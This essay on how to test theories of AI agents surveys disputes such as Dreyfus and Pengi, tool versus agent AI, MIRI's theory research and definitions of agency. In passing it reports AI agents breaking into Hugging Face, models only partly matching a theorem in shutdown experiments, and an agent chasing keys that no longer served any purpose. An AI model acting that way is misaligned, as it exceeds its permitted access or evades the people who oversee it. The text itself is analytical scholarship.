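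To catch this, the developer can set some questions aside and use them only once, at the end. But new questions of the same kind won't reveal whether the agent learned a narrow trick in training that works on all of them. Detecting that requires a second measure that played no part in the training and should improve if the theory is true.

### Generalising from one environment

Thousands of runs in one environment can still reveal very little about how an agent will do elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues (2026), for example, had to remove the locked doors to discover that their model tended to go after keys even when they were useless. The ranking of the two modules in ScienceWorld could also be specific to that environment. Memory should help most where new tasks resemble old ones, so it might beat self-reflection in a more repetitive world.

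Suppose an agent's success rate varies between environments with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that a single run, which either succeeds or fails, has a standard deviation of about 50 points. With $E$ environments chosen at random and $n$ runs in each, the standard error of the agent's average success rate, in percentage points, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{E} + \frac{50^2}{E\,n}}$$

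| How the researcher uses 400 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 400 runs in one environment | 10.3 points |
| 20 runs in each of 20 environments | 3.4 points |

The researcher with one environment may not notice the problem. The standard error calculated from those 400 runs alone is 2.5 points, which looks very precise but applies only to that environment. More runs there would reduce the 2.5, but the true standard error would stay above 10 points.

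It is often unclear what choosing environments at random would mean. A researcher can at least describe the environments the claim is meant to cover and test it in some where it seems most likely to fail.

### Whether any theory could still fail

One might object that this advice makes theories impossible to refute, because their defenders can always blame an agent's failure on the code, the training or the environment. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described scientific theories as having a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which scientists can blame when predictions fail. Gershman shows that protecting a well-supported theory in this way can be rational.

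His examples from astronomy suggest how to tell a good excuse from a bad one. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams attributed this to the pull of an unknown planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, which he called Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it does not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the orbit without it.

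Both excuses were reasonable when Le Verrier made them, because they gave other people something to look for. Someone defending a theory of agents can do the same. If an agent supposedly failed because it misread the picture on its screen, it should succeed when it gets the same information as text, and if it doesn't, the excuse has failed. The defender should write down this prediction, the number of runs and the score that will count as success before anyone runs the new test.

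Fixing these things in advance matters. A single planned success raised the earlier theory from 50 per cent to 69 per cent, given assumptions that were 60 per cent likely to be sound. Suppose a team instead builds up to five versions, each with different assumptions, and announces a success if any of them works. The chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.34^5 \approx 0.995$ if the theory is true and $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$ if it is false. An announced success therefore raises the theory's probability only to 54 per cent, and readers who don't know about the other versions will think it is much stronger evidence than it is.

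When teams implement a theory independently, its defenders cannot keep blaming the same assumption for every failure. The next table uses the same figures to show how repeated failures affect the theory. In the first two columns of percentages, each team makes its own assumptions. In the last, all the teams share the same assumptions, so any that are unsound for one team are unsound for all.

| Failures in a row | Started at 50%, separate assumptions | Started at 90%, separate assumptions | Started at 50%, shared assumptions |
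|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 81% | 33% |
| 2 | 19% | 68% | 29% |
| 3 | 10% | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 3% | 20% | 29% |

After five independent failures, even someone who was almost convinced of the theory at first should think it is probably false. But if the teams share assumptions, further failures soon stop making any difference, because a fault in those assumptions would explain them all just as well as the theory being false.

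Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, re-implemented Robert Axelrod's influential 1986 model of how social norms evolve, which simulates many interacting agents. They could get the opposite results by running it longer or slightly changing some of its parameters. Edmonds and Hales concluded that nobody should trust a simulation that others have not replicated. Yet Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, reported that, apart from a few classics, only the original developers had ever implemented most such models.

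Independence is harder to achieve with language-model agents. Two teams may write all their own code but build their agents on the same language model. The agents then share the model's training and any quirks it has, such as a bias toward keys. If both agents fail, the teams should repeat the test with a different model before giving up the theory.

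## Finding out why philosophers and engineers disagree

Repeating a test with a different model helps only if people disagree about what the test will show. In some disputes between philosophers and engineers, both sides would expect every experiment to come out the same way, and they go on arguing anyway. Four questions help to find out what such a dispute is about:

1. Do both sides describe the system at the same level?
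2. Are they making the same kind of claim about it?
3. Is there a result that they would predict differently?
4. If not, do they differ about what is worth knowing?

It makes sense to start with the first two questions, because people can answer them by talking. Each side writes down which features of the system it is taking into account, and whether its claim is a definition, a possibility, a tendency, a piece of advice or something else. Two people arguing about Menace can stop once they notice that one is describing how it played in a tournament and the other is describing what is inside its matchboxes.

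To answer the question about predictions, each side gives a probability for the same result before anyone runs the test. If an engineer thinks an agent has a 90 per cent chance of finishing a task and a philosopher thinks it has a 10 per cent chance, three runs will usually show who is closer. If they say 60 and 50 per cent, they will need about 200 runs. If nobody can think of a result to which the two sides would give different probabilities, building more agents won't settle the disagreement.

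Philosophers and engineers can easily end a dispute too soon by deciding that they are talking about different things. A good check is for each side to restate the other's claim in words the other accepts, and then say whether it now agrees. If it still doesn't, the dispute is about more than words.

### Dreyfus and the penguins

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI from the 1960s onwards. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) restates his strongest argument, which is about relevance. A program can store millions of facts, but it also has to determine which of them are relevant now. Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, proposed giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that list the facts normally relevant there. Dreyfus replied that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party, which would require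 another description, and so on without end.

He thought people avoid this regress because they don't start from facts. He took this idea from Martin Heidegger, who distinguished two ways we encounter things. Someone who stops to look at a hammer sees an object with properties, which Heidegger called present-at-hand. Someone busy hammering hardly notices the hammer and just responds to what the job requires. Heidegger called a hammer used this way ready-to-hand.

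Many engineers thought Dreyfus did not understand programming. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus called some programs impossible even though a beginner could write them. Papert also accused him of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe none existed.

The engineers had a better reply. *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (Agre, 1997) presents it fairly, although Agre had come to think the field was misguided. AI researchers were committed to a method, not to any particular mechanism. They expected each mechanism to prove inadequate eventually, but building it would expose problems and guide the design of the next one. On this view, showing that Minsky's descriptions fail is not an objection to AI.

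In March 1986 some graduate students got Dreyfus invited to speak at Minsky's old laboratory. The discussion that followed led to Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that plays an arcade game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other.

A conventional planner would name every block and penguin, record where each one is, and search for a good sequence of moves. With 50 blocks and 5 penguins, it would have 250 pairs of a block to kick and a penguin to aim at, and its records would go out of date whenever something moved. Pengi instead represents roles, such as "the block I am about to kick" or "the penguin that is chasing me". Different blocks fill a role at different times, and Pengi treats them alike. When something fills a role and is close enough, a rule selects the response, so Pengi needs no plan. Some of the work moves to the part of the program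 that watches the screen, which has to find whatever fills each role.

Dreyfus admitted that Agre had in one way understood Heidegger better than he had. Dreyfus had thought of the ready-to-hand as a class of objects, equipment, while Pengi responds only to what something is for. But Pengi's programmers had decided in advance what could be relevant and had written a fixed response for each case. Because Pengi acquires no skill and learns nothing, Dreyfus concluded that it avoids the problem of relevance without solving it. He called the approach a dead end, though he added that Agre had never claimed to be on the way to building a human being.

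Agre's own account explains why the two sides had found it so hard to talk. He sought out Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman because he wanted to know what was wrong with AI, and they started him reading Heidegger. He found the books impenetrable at first, partly because he, like his colleagues, tried to read everything as a description of a mechanism. In AI, an "idea" meant a method of building systems, and the field's history was mainly a list of systems that worked, so a critic who offered no method seemed to have missed the point. Pengi turned part of Heidegger's philosophy into a technique that engineers could discuss, but it left out the part that mattered most to Dreyfus.

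Asking the first two questions resolves much of this dispute. Agre described how a program and a game interact, and showed that an agent can play a fast game without planning. Dreyfus described what skilled activity is like for the person doing it, and claimed that human intelligence depends on it. Pengi can therefore succeed by Agre's description and still fail by Dreyfus's.

Both men would also have predicted that if someone added an exploding block to the game, Pengi would have no role for it. They might have differed about whether any machine can notice a new kind of relevance, which people can now test. Nobody gives a language model a list of what matters at a birthday party, yet it can answer sensible questions about one. This counts against anyone who thought no machine could do so, but Dreyfus's main target was hand-written facts and rules, and he had some hope for approaches based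 on the brain. The model that kept collecting keys after Arghal and colleagues had removed the doors shows that the problem remains.

Dreyfus thought that AI researchers could succeed only if they understood a carpenter's experience of feeling drawn to act. A score can't show whether a machine has this experience, and an engineer whose program works without it has little reason to care.

### Tool or agent

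In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of his objections was that its researchers assumed a very capable AI would be an agent. He thought it could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. Such a tool would calculate which action would most increase some quantity, explain the calculation, and leave the decision to the user. Karnofsky thought this would be safer and closer to how people already wrote software.

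Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute a month later. He argued that Google Maps is safe partly because everyone knows what a good route is and can see whether the map shows one. Users of a tool that recommended economic policies could not check every consequence. The highest-scoring plan might do harm that nobody had thought to ask about, so the tool would need a way to identify which consequences people would want to hear about.

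Gwern Branwen raised a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that people will build agents because agents get more done. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person, and it can learn faster because it chooses which information to collect.

To see how much waiting can matter, suppose a job has 200 steps, the AI takes 5 seconds on each, and a person takes a minute to approve a step.

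| Who approves what | Time for the whole job |
|---|---|
| Nobody approves anything | 17 minutes |
| A person approves every 20th step | 27 minutes |
| A person approves every step | 3 hours 37 minutes |

Branwen can cite the last row, and someone who shares Karnofsky's concern can cite the middle one, where a little oversight adds only ten minutes. But a lot can go wrong in the 19 steps between approvals.

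Language-model agents have made it clearer what philosophers and engineers were disagreeing about. A chatbot and a coding agent may contain the same model. The chatbot's output is text for a person to read, but when engineers connect the model to a computer's command line and run it in a loop, its output becomes commands. We can't say whether "the model" is a tool or an agent until we specify how much of the surrounding system the term includes.

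They were also making different kinds of claim. Karnofsky said that a capable tool was possible and advisable, while Branwen predicted what people would tend to build, so they could both be right. Branwen's prediction has held up well, since companies first released chatbots and then connected them to tools. But Karnofsky may still have been right about safety, because a person who had to approve each command might well have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

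Yudkowsky's objection still needs evidence. A researcher could plant flaws in plans of different lengths, ask reviewers to find them, and measure how quickly their success rate falls as the plans get longer. Even with those results, a company that wants the job done in 17 minutes and a regulator who wants every step approved could still disagree about how much delay is acceptable.

### Physics or biology

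MIRI was also at the centre of a dispute about theory. For years its researchers looked for mathematical accounts of ideal reasoning and decision-making, work they called highly reliable agent design. The theorems about FairBot came from research of this kind.

Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI safety grants at the Open Philanthropy Project, explained in 2017 why he doubted that MIRI's work on a theory of ideal agents would help much. He thought future AI systems might come from training methods to which such a theory did not easily apply. Few AI researchers outside MIRI found the work promising. Dewey put more hope in systems that learn from people how to reason.

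In *Realism about rationality* (2018), Richard Ngo suggested that disputes like this one came from a deeper belief about rationality. Some people think of rationality as physicists think of momentum, which a short formula defines exactly for every object. Ngo thought it was more like an organism's fitness. Fitness is a useful idea, but what makes an animal fit depends on many details of its body and surroundings.

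The contrast is not quite between having exact mathematics and lacking it, because biologists have exact formulas too. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a population of moths is dark, and that dark and pale moths leave $w_D$ and $w_P$ offspring each on average, all of their parent's colour. In the next generation the fraction of dark moths is

$$p' = \frac{p\,w_D}{p\,w_D + (1-p)\,w_P}$$

If half the moths are dark and they leave 10 per cent more offspring, the fraction rises to about 52 per cent. The formula is exact, but somebody has to count offspring to find $w_D$ and $w_P$, and count again if the trees change colour. The rule to maximise expected utility is similarly exact, but it does not specify a language model's utilities, and measuring them is difficult.

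The best-known defence of MIRI's approach is Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), an imaginary conversation in a world where people build rockets but have no theory of gravity. Mathematicians there study how to fire a cannonball from a perfectly round, airless planet so that it never comes down. A critic objects that real rockets are nothing like cannonballs. The mathematicians answer that until they understand the easy case, nobody should aim a rocket at the Moon.

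This is persuasive if minds have something like laws of motion, which is the point in dispute. Dreyfus assumes the opposite when he uses a joke about the Moon to criticise the humanoid robot Cog, whose makers, including Dennett, hoped to progress from insect-like robots to something like a person. Dreyfus's brother compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the Moon. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals, and Dennett told him that the work was going slowly and lacked graduate students. Each story is convincing because we already know that people get to the Moon by using physics rather than by climbing trees.

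In 2020, Issa Rice tried to find exactly where the sides disagree, and thought it was unclear even what the disagreement was about. Rice therefore set out several arguments for MIRI's research, each open to different objections. One is that the theory will be precise enough to build on, as engineers build chips on physics and programs on chips. Another is that the research makes people less confused, which could be valuable even without a precise theory. If Ngo is right, the first argument is doubtful, but the second may still hold.

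The two sides were often describing different systems, since the theorems concern ideal reasoners and Dewey was thinking about trained networks. Ngo's claim was also about what sort of theory is possible, while Dewey's was about what to fund, so someone could reject Ngo's view and still agree with Dewey.

Philosophers and engineers seem to predict different things about whether theory will tell us much about trained systems. The shutdown experiments are some of the best evidence on this so far, although they were not part of MIRI's programme. A theorem about idealised preferences led to a useful way to train language models, which should encourage the theorists. But the trained models only partly behaved as the theorem predicted, and researchers had to measure how far each one fell short.

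Part of the dispute is about how soon powerful AI will arrive. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought research very unlikely to succeed soon enough. That decision is only weak evidence about whether a theory of rationality is possible. Two people could agree about everything else in the dispute and still fund different research because one expects powerful AI in five years and the other in fifty.

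### Who gets to be called an agent

When developers call a program an agent, they usually mean something modest. According to *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025), a language model with access to software tools counts as an agent in current usage. The word is useful in practice because it distinguishes programs that need different controls. A program that can delete files needs permissions, spending limits and a log of its actions, while one that only answers questions mostly doesn't.

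Philosophers have proposed weaker, stronger and entirely different requirements for agency. Floridi (2023) called systems like ChatGPT agents without intelligence, because people had separated the ability to act successfully from any need to understand. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier (2023) replied that ChatGPT produces nothing meaningful without a person who writes the prompt and judges the result, and that the person and the program together make up a "collaborative agent" that is not without intelligence.

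van Lier also objects that Floridi and Sanders use the word so broadly that an earthquake counts as an agent, which makes "agent" hardly more informative than "cause". The objection applies better to their opening description, a system that brings about a change in its surroundings, than to the three conditions that they go on to add. Van Lier's alternative is that some things must be up to an agent. We can partly predict what it will do from its character and its past, but the agent settles the rest.

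*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* sets a threshold for agency. A system counts as an agent only if its history, abilities and surroundings shape what it does and which new goals it forms, and its actions change all three in turn. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack nuts with a stone may start trying the stone on other things. The paper concludes that the language-model systems of its time were not yet agents, because people still prescribed what the systems should learn. It makes a partial exception for some simulated characters in a game-like town, which kept memories and used them to plan.

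In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung describes a system's agency along five dimensions rather than by a single threshold: how far it pursues goals, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how well it plans ahead, and whether it acts for reasons.

Timaite and Castelle think all such accounts locate agency in the wrong place. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they hold that agency is something people attribute to each other, and that it requires accountability. Others can praise or blame an agent, and it can have rights and duties. They compared six definitions from AI research in the 1990s. All six described agents as controlling and designing their own behaviour, but only one mentioned obligations, and none mentioned praise, blame or a right to act. The six were chosen as typical examples, so the comparison doesn't measure how common each feature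 was.

Suppose a program reads a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests, and repeats this until they pass. Its weights never change, and it keeps no memory of the job afterwards. The accounts seem to imply the following.

| Account | What matters | Is the program an agent? | What might change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Using tools to carry out a task | Yes | Taking away its tools |
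| Floridi | Acting successfully, with or without intelligence | Yes | Finding that it cannot act successfully |
| *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* | A history of its own that shapes its actions and new goals | Not yet | A lasting memory from which it forms goals |
| Dung | Several abilities, mostly matters of degree | In some respects more than others | A change in any of those abilities |
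| Timaite and Castelle | Other people holding it accountable | Not unless somebody does | Users or courts treating it as answerable |

The people in the table could all expect the program to behave in the same way. Each is saying what agency is, so the program's success or failure at fixing bugs could not refute any of them. Once people say which account they are using, they have little reason to argue about the verdict.

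Timaite and Castelle reject talk of "more" or "less" agency, which seems to contradict Dung, but they are describing different things. Dung is describing something like a car's top speed, and Timaite and Castelle something like its licence for the road. The car has the same top speed whether or not officials have licensed it. Timaite and Castelle use self-driving cars as an example themselves, since California has both granted and withdrawn permission for them to drive.

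Timaite and Castelle disagree more deeply with van Lier. Van Lier wants to know whether a system is an agent so that we can decide how to treat it. We don't hold a cat responsible for scratching the couch, but we do hold a twelve-year-old responsible for writing on the wall, because we expect the child to understand why it is wrong. Timaite and Castelle think that holding something responsible is part of what makes it an agent. If they are right, we can't first examine a program to find out whether it is an agent and then decide whether to hold it responsible.

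They also suspect that companies call their products agents so that people will blame the product, rather than the company, when it does damage. To check whether the name matters in a particular contract, someone could replace "agent" with "program" throughout. If the supplier objects that it would now have to pay for the damage, the argument was about money, whereas if nobody objects, the name was harmless.

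### How far critics and builders connect

Gardner and Baulin tried to measure the distance between critical and practical writing on agents. They used a systematic literature review to draw a graph of 98 concepts, linking two concepts when a source explicitly connected them. They sorted the concepts into six categories: theories, architectures, kinds of system, methods, applications and critiques.

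They then looked for links that seemed to be missing. For example, reinforcement learning is a method, and Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, is a critique. If no source connects the two but both are linked to a third concept, that concept adds to the score for methods and critiques. This pair of categories scored highest, with 52, followed by applications and critiques with 45. Gardner and Baulin conclude that the field has plenty of methods and criticism but too little work that applies one to the other.

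They also estimated each concept's influence with PageRank, which gives a concept more weight if other influential concepts link to it. They compared the periods before 2015, from 2015 to 2021, and since 2022. Critiques and kinds of system remained the most influential categories, while the influence of theories stayed low. They read this as a lasting gap between critical debate and practice.

The gap may well be real, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. A pair of large categories has more missing links to count. Two categories of 20 concepts each have 400 possible links between them, while two categories of 10 have 100, so the first pair could score four times as high even if both were equally well connected. Gardner and Baulin compare the scores only with each other. Comparing them with scores from a graph with randomly shuffled links would show how much of the 52 is due to size.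 A high score also requires shared neighbours, so it partly shows that critics and builders are writing about the same things. The graph itself depends on what the reviewers read, and a second team with its own reading list could find out how much.

### Which disputes can end

Each of the four disputes has one part that careful description can settle, one that needs evidence, and one that will probably remain unresolved even with both.

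| Dispute | Ends once people state the level and the kind of claim | Waits on evidence | Likely to persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and AI | Whether Pengi succeeded | Whether machines can recognise new kinds of relevance | Whether builders need an account of human experience |
| Tool or agent | Whether a given language model is one or the other | Whether people can check a capable tool's plans | How much delay to accept for the sake of oversight |
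| Physics or biology | Whether a theorem about ideal agents is a claim about trained ones | Whether theory predicts trained systems well enough to build on | What to fund when time may be short |
| The name "agent" | Whether a coding program is an agent | Whether users and courts come to hold such programs accountable | Who should pay for the damage |

The last column mostly concerns aims, methods and incentives. People can make progress on these by bargaining, dividing the work or changing the rules about who pays, but a better experiment will help only a little.

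For disagreements about method, Agre recommended that AI researchers keep "one foot planted in the craft work of design" and the other in criticism of their own field. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) describes the result as treating AI as philosophy in mathematical form, with metaphors and assumptions that came from a particular history. A philosopher who wants engineers to act on an objection can follow Agre's example by turning the objection into a technique or a test case, and then say what the translation leaves out. Doing both kinds of work is hard to keep up. Agre spent several years trying to reform AI from within, then left for the social sciences because he felt he had said everything he could through computer programs.
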